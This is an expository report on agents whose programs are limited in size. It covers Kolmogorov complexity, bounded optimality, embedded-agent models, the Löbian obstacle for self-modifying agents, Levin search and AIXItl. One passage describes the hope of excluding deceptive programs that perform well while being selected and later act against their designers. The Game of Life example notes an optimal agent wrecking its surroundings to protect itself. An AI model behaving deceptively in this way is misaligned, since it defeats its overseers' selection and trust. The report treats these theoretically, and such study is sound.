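# Agents with bounded description length and what bounded size can guarantee

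## Agents as programs and how their size is measured

An agent with bounded description length is one whose program may take up no more than a fixed number of bits. The idea combines two older fields, algorithmic information theory and the study of bounded rationality. Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s, measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The study of bounded rationality concerns what counts as a good decision for an agent with limited means of reaching one. Together they raise the question of what can be known in advance about an agent if its program must fit within a given number of bits.

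### Agents, environments and policies

This report uses the agent model from Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, then the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, which the agent should maximize over time. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's next action from the history. For example, a thermostat's observations are temperatures, its actions are "heat on" and "heat off", and its policy might be to turn the heat on whenever the last reading was below 19 degrees.

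A policy is an abstract rule, and a program is one way of carrying it out. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) distinguishes policies, programs, and the machines that run the programs. Separating policies from programs matters because many programs of different lengths can carry out the same policy, and some policies cannot be carried out by any program.

### Description length

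Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. One is a row of a thousand 9s, which a phrase of about 25 characters pins down completely. The other is random, and nothing much shorter than the digits themselves will do. ("A random thousand-digit number" is short, but it fits far too many numbers to describe any one of them.)

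Programs give an exact measure of an agent's size. The measure uses a reference machine, which is a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can imitate every other computer. The description length of an object is the number of bits in a program or other code that specifies it on the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on that machine. For an agent, the object is the policy, and the relevant program turns histories into actions. By convention, these programs mark their own end, so no complete program is the beginning of another. This adds a few bits but helps later, when the lengths are converted into probabilities.

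No program can compute K(x) for every x. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, derives the proof from Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that takes more than twenty syllables to describe" (a phrase that describes it in seventeen). Suppose some program M did compute K. A second program could then go through all strings in order, run M on each, and output the first string whose complexity exceeds a bound B. It would contain M, a few instructions, and B, which takes about 2 log₂ B bits to write. If M and the instructions take 1,000 bits and B is 2,000, the total is about 1,023 bits. This program would output a string that supposedly has no program of 2,000 bits or fewer, which is a contradiction, so M cannot exist.

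The length of any program for x is an upper bound on K(x). A designer can therefore confirm that an agent meets a size limit, but has no general method for showing that no shorter program would do the same job.

### How much the choice of machine matters

Suppose we measure lengths on two universal machines, U and V. Since U is universal, it can imitate V by running a fixed program called an interpreter. Putting the interpreter in front of any program for V gives a program for U. Hence K on U is at most K on V plus the interpreter's length, which is the same for every x. The same argument works with U and V swapped, so changing the machine changes all shortest lengths by at most a constant. This is the invariance theorem. In a 1965 passage quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov guessed that the lengths measured on reasonable machines would differ by hundreds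 of bits rather than tens of thousands, which is little enough to let people speak of "the" complexity of *War and Peace*.

The invariance theorem does not limit how large the constant can be. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, describes a machine that outputs a particular string of a million coin tosses when given the one-bit input 0. When the input begins with 1, the machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as an ordinary computer would, so it is still universal. Suppose we build a similar machine in which the input 0 starts a powerful agent whose shortest program on an ordinary machine is a million bits long. On this machine the agent has a description length of one bit, so it meets even the strictest size limit. The theorem still holds because the constant for converting description lengths from this machine to the ordinary one is about a million bits, enough to cover the whole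 agent. The constant in the other direction is one bit, so ordinary programs are almost exactly as long as before.

A limit in bits therefore has meaning only relative to a machine, and researchers have looked for a correct one. Rathmanner and Hutter ask for a "natural" machine, one with a short interpreter on some agreed reference computer, but concede that choosing the most natural reference computer is circular. Müller let universal computers imitate one another at random, hoping that contrived machines would be rare in the long run. He proved that the process never settles into a stable distribution, and he argues that other attempts will fail too, because relabeling a machine's outputs always gives an equally good machine.

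A ten-line script that calls a library of ten million lines is a short program only if the library counts as part of the machine. The sensible remedy is to choose the machine before anyone designs the agent and to count everything added afterwards toward the agent's size. On a plain machine, a few hundred bits hardly matter when the limit is a million, but they could determine whether an agent fits under a limit of 300.

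### Counting programs, and tables against rules

There is one binary string of length zero, two of length one, four of length two, and so on, so there are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^*l* = 2^(*l*+1) − 1 programs of at most *l* bits. For *l* = 10 that is 2,047, and for *l* = 100 it is about 2.5 × 10^30. Russell and Subramanian's example is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, or 67,108,864 bits, which can be filled in 2^67,108,864 ways. These counts are upper bounds, since many strings never produce any output and many others duplicate each other. They are finite, so it makes sense to speak of the best program under a size limit.

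A lookup table is the easiest example of what a size limit excludes. It is a policy that stores a separate answer for every possible history and uses no pattern shared between them. Suppose an agent receives up to 30 binary observations, one at a time, and chooses between two actions. Its own past actions need no entries, because they follow from the observations and the table. There are 2^31 − 1 possible sequences of 0 to 30 observations, so the table needs about 2.1 billion one-bit entries, or about 268 megabytes. Allowing one more observation doubles the table's size. At 300 observations, the table would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The rule "repeat the last observation" takes a few bytes and works for any number of observations.

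A large table can still have a short description length. If all 2.1 billion entries follow the rule "repeat the last observation", a short program can print the whole table. Tables without a pattern need long programs, and almost all tables are like that. By a counting argument that Bédard gives for strings, fewer than one table in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the table itself, because there are too few short programs to describe more of them.

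Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a table with no size limit can copy the first steps of any policy, even one that no program computes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a table that copies 30 steps comes within 0.9^30, or about 0.04, of the original policy's value on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a table exists, but there may be no way to find its entries.

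### Four limits that are easy to confuse

"Small agent" can mean at least four things. The size limit *l* applies to the initial program, the code an agent starts with before it has observed, stored or rewritten anything. Other limits cap the working memory the agent uses while it runs, the computation steps it takes per action (the time limit *t*), or the number of distinct internal states it can carry from one action to the next. The agents below, which run on an ordinary computer, show that these quantities are only weakly related.

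| Agent | Initial program | Working memory | Steps per action | States between actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last observation | a few bytes | 1 bit | a handful | 2 |
| Patternless table for 30 observations | about 268 megabytes | about 31 bits | a handful | about 2.1 billion |
| Repeat the observation from halfway back, after a million observations | a few dozen bytes | at least 500,000 bits | a handful | at least 2^500,000 |
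| Count to 2^100, then repeat the last observation | a few dozen bytes | about 100 bits | more than 10^30 | 2 |

At a billion steps a second, the agent in the last row would need about 40 trillion years for each action. Russell and Subramanian make the same point with chess. A short program can find the ideal move in any position by searching every line of play to the end, but it will lose tournament games because it runs out of time.

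Authors differ in what they cap. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studies predictors of limited length with unlimited time and storage, whereas Hutter sets separate limits on length (*l*) and time (*t*) for a computable agent called AIXItl. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, describe agents that the environment computes and can modify. A cap on the initial program of such an agent limits only its starting point.

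### Limits, penalties and the universal prior

A size limit is a hard cutoff: a program of *l* bits is in and a program of *l* + 1 bits is out, however good it is. A prior, which is a set of starting probabilities for hypotheses, can penalise length without forbidding it. Say each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting weight. Compare a short hypothesis that treats every observation as a coin toss with one that is ten bits longer and predicts every observation correctly. The longer one starts 1,024 times less likely. Each correct prediction doubles its relative standing, so after ten observations the two are level, and after twenty the longer one is 1,024 times more likely. Under a hard limit that shut it out, no amount of evidence would bring it back. (Some priors charge for running time as well as length.)

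Solomonoff's universal prior is the best-known penalty of this kind. It gives each hypothesis that a program can express a weight of about 2^−n, where n is the length of its shortest program. Bédard proves that the probability of the reference machine outputting x when fed random bits matches 2^−K(x) up to a constant factor. Requiring programs to be self-ending keeps the total weight from exceeding 1, when it could otherwise be infinite. To predict, Solomonoff's method averages the forecasts of all hypotheses, weighting each by its prior and by how well it has fitted the data so far. Leike and Hutter note that if some program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions over the whole infinite future stays within a constant multiple of that program's length. Changing the reference machine changes this bound only by a constant. Nobody can compute the method exactly.

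AIXI is Hutter's extension of this scheme from predicting to acting. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, weights them by the universal prior, updates on the history, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that no agent gets a higher average reward than AIXI over all these environments under that prior, though AIXI does not get the highest reward in every one. AIXI is also incomputable, so no program of any length implements it. Its dependence on the reference machine is much worse than that of Solomonoff prediction, because for an agent that acts, a bad choice of machine can do damage that experience does not repair. Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior with heavy weight on an environment that gives no further reward once the agent departs from some chosen policy. AIXI with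 this prior follows that policy for as long as it expects more than a very small reward from it, so it never collects the evidence that would show that departing does not end its rewards.

### What a cap on size might guarantee

People have hoped that limits on size could provide three kinds of guarantee. The most direct concerns how well the best agent under a given limit performs and which tasks it cannot do however long it runs. The second concerns safety. A deceptive program performs well while its designers are selecting it because doing so serves an aim that later leads it to act against them, and one might hope that a tight enough limit rules out such programs. The third concerns internal structure. An agent of a few thousand bits cannot store 2.1 billion unrelated answers, so if it does well across that many histories, some part of it must exploit a pattern they share, and it might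 be possible to prove what that part is.

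## The best agent under a size limit

A size limit leaves a finite number of programs, so at least one scores as high as any other. The hard part is choosing how to score them. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, score each program by what happens when a given machine runs it. Orseau and Ring keep this idea but make the machine and the agent running on it part of the agent's environment.

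### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian reach their definition by rejecting two others. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real program behaves this way, because the moment to act has usually passed before the program can work out the best action. Under metalevel rationality, the agent carries out whichever computation gives the best result for each decision, taking into account the time the computation uses. But choosing that computation is often harder than solving the original problem. Designers control an agent's actions and computations only indirectly, by writing its program, so Russell and Subramanian maximize over programs.

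Let M be a machine with a fixed speed and memory. Let V(p, M, E) be the utility of everything that happens when M runs program p in environment E. The designer does not know which environment the agent will meet, and gives each one a probability w(E). A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher value of

Σ w(E) × V(p, M, E), summed over all environments E.

This definition needs no separate penalty for time, because the environment keeps changing while the program computes. If a chess program runs out of time, V scores the game as a loss. The size limit comes from M, whose memory caps the length of the program. One of the programs that fit in 8 megabytes must therefore be the best at chess, although Russell and Subramanian say they do not yet know which.

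### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian turned to a much smaller problem so that they could prove an agent optimal. A sorting machine reads the postal code on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It has a set of ready-made recognition rules, each with a known accuracy and running time. A program is a list of rules to run in order. When the next letter is about to arrive, the machine uses the result of the most accurate rule that has finished.

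If the machine knows exactly when the next letter will come, the best program is a single rule, the most accurate one that finishes in time. Lists become useful when the arrival time is uncertain. Take three rules with accuracies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and let the deadline fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds with equal probability. The most accurate rule finishes in time only 30% of the time, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the first rule and then the second gives an answer of quality 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, and of quality 0.5 if it falls later. That is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, which no other list beats. (The middle rule alone does equally well here.)

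In a simulation with 40 neural networks as the rules, the best list and the best single network both peaked at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the list earned about 7% more utility on the same hardware. Its performance also declined less when arrival times varied more.

The best program is easy to find here because the programs have a simple form. Russell and Subramanian prove that at least one of the best lists runs its rules in order of increasing accuracy, which still leaves 2^40, or about a trillion, possible lists drawn from 40 networks. Their algorithm builds the best list from the best shorter ones, and needs on the order of a million steps if the networks' running times are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds. It works only for lists of known rules, so it can't be used to search all the programs that fit in 8 megabytes.

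The machine can also learn its rules from examples. Suppose each learned rule is within 0.02 of the best rule with the same running time, and each accuracy estimate is within 0.01 of the true value. Then the program built from these rules is within 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 of the optimum. This guarantee applies only relative to other lists of such rules.

### Allowing a constant factor

Strict bounded optimality is defined for one exact machine. On a small machine, a little more speed or memory can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian feared that the strict notion was too strong to yield many general results. Computer scientists who study running times deal with the same problem by ignoring constant factors. This lets them apply a result from one computer to another and reuse an algorithm as part of a larger one.

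Asymptotic bounded optimality allows the same slack. A program has this property if, for some constant k and all sufficiently complex environments, its worst result on a machine k times as fast is at least as good as any rival's worst result on the original machine. Another version of the definition gives the program k times the memory instead.

The slack lets a single program handle any deadline. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose a rival program has *s* seconds. Some deadline in the series is at least *s* but less than 2*s*. The runs through that one take less than 4*s* seconds in total, so a machine four times as fast finishes them within *s* seconds. With the three mail-sorting rules, the fast machine has the answer of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds, while the best list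 on the original machine needs 7 seconds to reach 0.5.

For an agent with a strict size limit, the weaker notion guarantees much less. A program that needs k times the memory to match the best program of *l* bits may do badly within *l* bits, and the definition sets no upper limit on k. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program "unless k were enormous". They also expect good designs to stay stable only on machines of moderate power, because each change of size matters on a very small machine and perfect rationality is achievable on a very powerful one.

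### Putting the agent inside its environment

In Russell and Subramanian's model, the environment can make an agent fail but cannot damage its code. Orseau and Ring remove this protection in stages.

The starting point is Legg's measure of intelligence, the total reward an agent earns across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI scores highest, but the measure ignores how much computation an agent uses. An agent built to Legg's specification would compute forever without taking an action.

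Orseau and Ring combine Legg's measure with bounded optimality. They keep the broad mixture of environments but allow the agent only *t* computation steps per action and *l* bits of memory, which must hold both its code and its working data. (The next section covers AIXItl, which has similar limits.) In each cycle the agent outputs an action and the program it will run in the next cycle, so the best agent must choose good successor programs as well as good actions. No program can compute the scores exactly, but the agent with the highest score is a computable program.

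The next stage moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. The agent now proposes its next program, which the environment may accept, alter or erase. Separate channels for actions and observations become unnecessary, because the environment can read the agent's memory and write to it.

An environment that can read an agent's code can treat two agents differently even if they act alike, which an environment that receives only actions cannot do. Orseau and Ring remark that for every agent there is an environment that gives that agent a reward of 0 at every step and gives all other agents 1. Hence no embedded agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run, so "best" can only mean best on average under some chosen weighting of environments.

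At this stage an outside machine with unlimited computing power still runs the agent's code. In the last stage the environment runs it, just as the physical world runs every real computer. The time limit *t* then disappears, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets.

### The value equation

Write π₁ for the bits that make up the agent at the start, code and data together, and πᵢ for the bits that make it up at step i. Orseau and Ring define the best agent as the π₁ of at most *l* bits that has the highest value V(π₁), where

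V(π₁…πᵢ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πᵢ | π₁…πᵢ₋₁) × [γᵢ u(π₁…πᵢ) + V(π₁…πᵢ)], summed over all possible πᵢ.

Here ρ is the environment. It gives the probability that the agent will consist of the bits πᵢ at step i, given everything the agent has been so far. The utility function u assigns the history so far a value between 0 and 1. The weights γᵢ set how much each step counts, and they add up to 1. The equation defines the value of a history recursively, as the expected utility of the next step plus the value of the longer history that results. V(π₁) is therefore the expected weighted total of all future utility. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau describes the problem as finding the best way to set the initial bits of a given block of memory on some computer in the world.

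Orseau and Ring had to add the limit *l* because the best initial program might otherwise be infinitely long. The agent has learned nothing before the first step, so anything it knows at that point must come from its initial program. Suppose an environment gives slightly more reward for each further correct digit of an endless, patternless sequence. For every finite program, there is a longer one that stores another digit and gets more reward, so no finite program is the best. With a limit, there are only finitely many candidates, so a best one exists.

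They read *l* as the number of bits programmers are willing to use for the agent's initial program, π₁. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) ties *l* to the hardware that will hold the program, and adds that a finite environment would make the limit unnecessary. On either reading, the limit applies only to π₁, not to later versions of the agent.

### An agent with a heart

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on the cells around it. The agent starts as a square of *l* cells, and its initial program is the pattern of on and off cells in that square. With *l* = 10,000, the square measures 100 by 100, and there are 2^10,000 ways to fill it. The cells outside the square can start in any state.

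The square contains a small pattern that Orseau and Ring call the agent's heart. Utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 once it is gone. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may come in from outside and destroy it. If the first thousand steps count equally and later ones don't count, a square whose heart survives for 300 steps on average has a value of about 0.3. The best square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. To protect its heart, a square may have to detect gliders and respond to them, and if *l* is large enough, the best square may do so intelligently.

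The automaton has no separate processor or memory for the agent. The same rule updates every cell, and after a few steps there may be no clear boundary between the agent and its surroundings. The heart may drift out of the original square. The square also doesn't have to contain a description of the utility function, which Orseau and Ring use only to choose between squares.

### What follows from the definition

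A best program exists for every length limit *l*, because only finitely many programs fit within the limit and each has a value between 0 and 1. The best value cannot fall as *l* grows, since every program that fits within 1,000 bits also fits within 1,001. Because the value can never exceed 1, the gains from extra bits must eventually become negligible.

The second guarantee applies only to the best program. Designers who are allowed longer programs may well find a worse one than before. The definition also doesn't determine how fast the value rises, at what length it levels off, or whether it ever gets far above zero. For example, if gliders fill the grid, even the best of the 2^10,000 squares may lose its heart within a few steps.

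A designer would need to know ρ to compute any of these values, and Orseau and Ring concede that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", meaning the universe we live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that their framework has no formula for estimating ρ, because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes.

A search through all short programs is possible when the task is narrow enough. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) considers every program up to a length L and picks the one that solves a fixed set of training tasks with the least total computation. Some programs never halt, so the search alternates between running each one and running a slow procedure that is certain to find an answer. This ensures that every trial ends and that the search finds a true optimum. But Sunehag notes that the selected program may not save any computation on future tasks.

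The definition also does not specify the utility function. In the heart example, the score does not depend on what happens to the rest of the grid, so a square that wrecks everything around it ranks first if doing so keeps its heart intact slightly longer. A larger *l* makes the best program better at whatever u rewards, including anything it rewards by mistake.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) grant that the model seems to capture all the problems of being part of one's environment, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Orseau had answered similar complaints in the interview with MIRI. He said that the framework is general enough to describe a stone, but that the real world has no sharp line around an agent either, especially one that can copy itself onto many computers.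 To those who found the framework too hard to use, he replied, "don't blame the framework, blame the real world." That is a fair defense of the model as a description, but it does not make the model any more informative about a particular agent. Russell and Subramanian could prove something about their mail sorter only because they had assumed a great deal.

### When the chooser is an agent too

Another difficulty is that an agent that is part of its environment may have to predict its own computations, including the prediction it is making, to predict the consequences of its actions. Orseau and Ring say that their framework avoids this problem entirely. It assigns each program a value and selects the program with the highest value. That program may reason about itself or not, whichever works better.

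Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that an agent that can rewrite itself faces its programmers' original problem again, because it has to choose its own next version. In their model, the agent has a safe default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only with a formal proof that the suggestion's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. If everything the agent's logical theory proves is true, the agent never does worse than its default.

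Now suppose the suggestion is that the agent become a new version that works in the same way. The old version cannot foresee every choice the new one will make, so it needs a general argument that the new version will act only on proofs and that whatever it proves is true. If both versions use the same theory, that theory has to prove that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, shows that a consistent theory cannot do this in general. An agent that relies on standard set theory therefore cannot use this argument to approve even an obviously safe rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle.

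Simply letting the agent trust its successors leads to a different failure. Suppose an agent's only goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. At each step, it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent without this trust cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button at once.

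Fallenstein and Soares describe two partial solutions. The simpler one uses a ladder of theories, each with an added assumption that the theory below it proves only truths. An agent on the seventh rung can approve a successor on the sixth, so it can justify seven rewrites before it reaches the bottom. The other uses an infinite series of theories. Each implies that the next is reliable, but only for claims that a computer can check one time step at a time, such as "up to time n, the AI does not destroy the world". This permits any number of rewrites. They still consider a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

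Orseau and Ring's claim is correct for their definition, since V gives every program a value whether or not anyone can work it out. But they also say that programmers are part of the environment, so anyone who uses the definition to choose a program is inside the world and still faces the difficulty of working out those values.

The problem may be less severe for agents that work with probabilities instead of proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (*Understanding Trust*, 2025) note that Löb's theorem does not apply to such agents. They sketch a proof that an agent which picks the policy with the highest expected utility never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. For any such policy, another produces the same outward behavior without the modification, and the two are equally good if utility depends only on outward behavior. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying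 because the agent chooses its whole policy at once and never has to trust a later version of itself. The proof also needs the environment to be fair, meaning that it does not punish an agent for how it thinks. Orseau and Ring's environments can read the agent's code, and the one that gives no reward to a single chosen agent is unfair in this sense.

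## Searching all short programs: Levin search and AIXItl

A size limit guarantees that a best program exists, but the definitions in the last section give no way of finding it. Trying every program that fits runs into trouble because some never stop, and most of those that do give wrong answers. Leonid Levin found a way around both problems in 1973.

### Levin search

Levin search works on problems where a proposed answer is easy to check. For example, one multiplication shows whether two proposed factors of a large number are right. The search runs all programs in parallel and gives each program p a fraction 2^−l(p) of the computing time, where l(p) is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time, and an 11-bit program gets half as much. The encoding marks where each program ends, so these fractions never add up to more than 1. The search checks each answer a program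 outputs and stops at the first correct one.

Suppose p needs *s* steps to produce a correct answer and have it checked. It gets one step in every 2^l(p), so it finishes by the time the whole search has taken 2^l(p) × *s* steps. Some other program may succeed sooner. Hence, for every program p that solves the problem,

time of Levin search ≤ 2^l(p) × (running time of p + time to check its answer).

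The search therefore does at least as well as the best compromise between a short program and a fast one. (The logarithm of that best compromise is a measure known as Levin complexity, or Kt.)

An ordinary computer has to take turns between programs. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version that works in rounds, with a budget that starts at 2 steps and doubles each round. In a round with budget T, every program p of at most log₂ T bits runs from the beginning for T × 2^−l(p) steps. For example, a 3-bit program that needs 8 steps gets 1 step when the budget is 8, then 2, then 4, and all 8 when the budget is 64. The rounds together take at most 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 126 steps, while a truly parallel search would need at most 2^3 × 8 = 64. Working in rounds about doubles the bound in this example, and at worst quadruples it, when a program narrowly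 fails to finish in the round before.

The length of the solver matters far more than these factors. Suppose a program solves the problem in one microsecond, including the check. If the program is 20 bits long, Levin search takes at most about 1 second. At 50 bits the bound is 36 years, and at 100 bits, roughly twelve characters of text, it is 4 × 10^16 years, or about three million times the age of the universe.

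In theory, Levin search is still optimal up to a constant factor, because the factor 2^l(p) depends on the solver and not on the size of the puzzle. If some program solves puzzles of n digits in time proportional to n², checks included, then so does Levin search, even if nobody knows what that program is.

Cleverer search methods also offer little improvement over Levin search beyond a constant factor. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) discusses a crude variant that runs program 1 every second step, program 2 every fourth step, program 3 every eighth, and so on. The thousandth program gets only one step in 2^1,000, far less than under Levin's schedule, but the variant is slower than Levin search by only a constant factor because Levin search is itself one of the programs it runs. That constant is large enough that Hutter recommends Levin's schedule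 in practice.

Levin search sets no limit on program size, but a limit on total time imposes one. A machine that takes a billion steps a second completes about 3 × 10^16 steps in a year, so a year-long search would not run any program of 55 bits or more.

### Proofs in place of checks

Many tasks have no quick way to check an answer. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices (square tables of numbers). The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ operations, and a cleverer one takes on the order of n^2.81. As far as Hutter knew, checking a proposed product takes about as long as computing it. Levin search would have to check a huge number of wrong products.

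Hutter's solution is to search for programs that come with a proof that they are correct. The algorithm starts from a formal specification of the problem, which can be a slow program that solves it, and divides its time between three processes:

- One process gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some program p always gives the specified answer and never takes longer than a stated time bound.
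- Another 10% goes to computing these time bounds for the input at hand. As in Levin search, shorter programs and bounds get more of the time.
- The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest bound so far. It runs for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, and switches at the next restart if a faster program has turned up.

For any program p with such a proof and a time bound t_p(x) on input x, the total time is at most

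5 × t_p(x) + d × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c.

The restarts multiply the running time by at most 4, and since only 80% of the time goes to these runs, the total factor is 4/0.8 = 5. The numbers d and c depend on p but not on x. If a program provably multiplies matrices in about n² log n steps, Hutter's algorithm is already within a factor of 5 of that time for large enough matrices, even if nobody has discovered the program yet.

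The exponential factors are now in the constants, whose bounds Hutter calls "tremendous". The number d is 40 × 2^(length of p + length of its time bound), and c is on the order of 40 × 2^(proof length + 1) × (proof length)². For a proof of 100 bits, c is about 10^36 steps, or 3 × 10^19 years at a billion steps a second. Levin search multiplies the running time by its enormous factor, whereas Hutter's algorithm adds c once per input, so c becomes negligible only for inputs that would take even longer to process.

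Chedid proposes a simpler algorithm that also searches through proofs, and derives a running time within a factor of about (proof length)² of the best program's, with no large constant added. But the derivation assumes that the search ends within the time bound of the program it finds. The search has enough time to write out a 100-bit proof only when its budget reaches 100 × 2^100 steps, so the exponential overhead remains on any input of practical size.

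Some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of longer and faster ones. Hutter's algorithm avoids this by ignoring programs without proofs of correctness. It consists of the problem's specification plus a fixed search routine, so it is short if the specification is short. Hutter concludes that a program essentially as fast as any provably correct one is also among the shortest that provably solve the problem. Longer programs can save a constant amount of time, but the constants here are so large that this saving may be all that matters.

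### How AIXItl chooses its actions

An agent's actions are harder to check than a factorization, because their value depends on rewards that may arrive much later. AIXI measures this value as the expected future reward under the universal prior, which no program can compute. Hutter deals with this in AIXItl by making every candidate program output, in each cycle, both an action and a claim about how much future reward the program will collect if the agent follows it.

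AIXItl admits only programs that provably never overestimate their own expected reward, whatever the history. Without this requirement, a program that always reported the maximum value would win every comparison. A program can meet the requirement even though the true value is incomputable, because it can approximate the highest achievable value from below. It can run the approximation for a fixed number of steps, then output the value it has reached and the corresponding action. With more steps, this value gets arbitrarily close to the true optimum.

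AIXItl has three settings: the size limit *l*, the time limit *t*, and a maximum proof length. It works as follows.

1. Go through every string up to the maximum proof length, and keep each program for which some string proves that it never overrates itself.
2. Discard the programs longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history for up to *t* steps. A program that has not answered by then gets a claim of 0.
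4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.
5. Receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 3.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has 100 cycles left. Program A would earn 40 on average and outputs a claim of 35. Program B would earn 62 and outputs a claim of 60. Program C would earn 90, but the highest claim it can justify in the time available is 10. AIXItl follows B in this cycle, then compares all the programs again in the next cycle and may follow a different one.

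Hutter first considered a more direct design, in which AIXI's prior covers only environments with short, fast programs and the agent plans by brute force. The resulting guarantee covers only rivals that also plan by brute force, while AIXItl competes with programs of any design. In chess, brute-force planners examine every line of play to a fixed depth, and Hutter points out that they are very poor players.

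### What the guarantee covers

Hutter proves that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program that is at most *l* bits long, takes at most *t* steps per cycle, and has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its future reward. He means that, after every history, the program that AIXItl follows outputs an estimate of future reward at least as high as the other program's.

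AIXItl takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps per cycle. If each program gets one second per action, AIXItl needs about 12 days per action for *l* = 20, 36 million years for *l* = 50, and 4 × 10^22 years for *l* = 100. Before the first action, it also has to check all proofs of up to P bits, which takes on the order of 2^P × P² steps. Hutter expects this to be the larger computation, since a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

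AIXItl thus breaks the time limit it imposes on its candidates, but its own program is short. The program needs a fixed number of bits for the procedure, plus enough to write down the three settings. For *l* = 100, a billion steps per action and proofs of 10,000 bits, the settings take roughly 50 bits. Raising *l* to a million adds only about 13 bits.

The proof requirement makes the guarantee much weaker than "as good as the best program of *l* bits", because the guarantee compares the rewards programs claim, not the rewards they would earn. In the example above, program C would earn 28 more than B, yet AIXItl ignores C and still satisfies the theorem. A strong chess program might be in C's position, picking excellent moves without being able to derive any useful lower limit on its expected reward over all computable environments.

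Hutter doubts that a sufficiently complex program can make good decisions with no justification at all, but accepts that it may not be possible to turn a program's reasons into a usable estimate in reasonable time. Some programs that never overrate themselves may also have no proof of this, or only a proof that exceeds the maximum length.

Switching between programs also causes difficulty, because each one has to continue from a history that other programs helped create. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through, which is usually hard even for a better player. A program whose strategy takes fifty cycles to produce results may lose control after ten. Switching does less harm when the task consists of separate episodes, such as a series of games.

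### AIXItl inside its environment

The theorem also assumes that the environment receives only the agent's actions. An agent on a real computer affects the world in other ways too, and these effects can matter, for example in a trading game.

Suppose AIXItl runs on a robot that carries goods worth $1. It meets a second robot that carries goods worth $100 and will swap if it can be sure that the first robot will hand over its goods. The second robot can't simulate anything as large as AIXItl, so it inspects eight of the first robot's memory registers and trades only if they hold a short program that will drop the goods on the next turn and do nothing else. A few lines of hand-written code pass this test and get the $100. AIXItl never passes, no matter how often it plays, because its actions control only the output register and can't rewrite the others.

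A less contrived version does not require inspecting code. Two agents earn 2 points each if they cooperate. The first can earn 3 by exploiting the second, but working out how takes heavy computation, which produces heat. The second agent refuses to cooperate whenever it detects heat, which leaves both with 1. AIXItl runs an enormous number of programs before every action, so it gives off heat even when it is going to cooperate, and it earns only 1 point.

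In these games, any agent that arranges its memory suitably or computes little enough gets the higher reward, whereas the unfair environments in the previous section punish one chosen agent whatever it does.

One reply is that AIXItl can play the trading game if its designers connect it differently. Its actions could be whole programs, which the robot runs for a while before restoring AIXItl from a backup. This works if the second robot tolerates the backup, and it shows that AIXItl can modify itself in some ways. But the designers have to foresee the need, and AIXItl still can't control the backup or understand that it would not survive losing it. Another reply is that the hand-written code wins because its author knew the rules. A general learner with free access to its own code would probably break itself before it learned them. That is a good reason not to expect any agent to win from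 a blank start, but it does not show that AIXItl is at least as good as every program within its limits.

Hutter acknowledges a related problem for robots. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, which leaves it no time to learn from the mistake. He concludes that such a robot needs some built-in abilities to survive.

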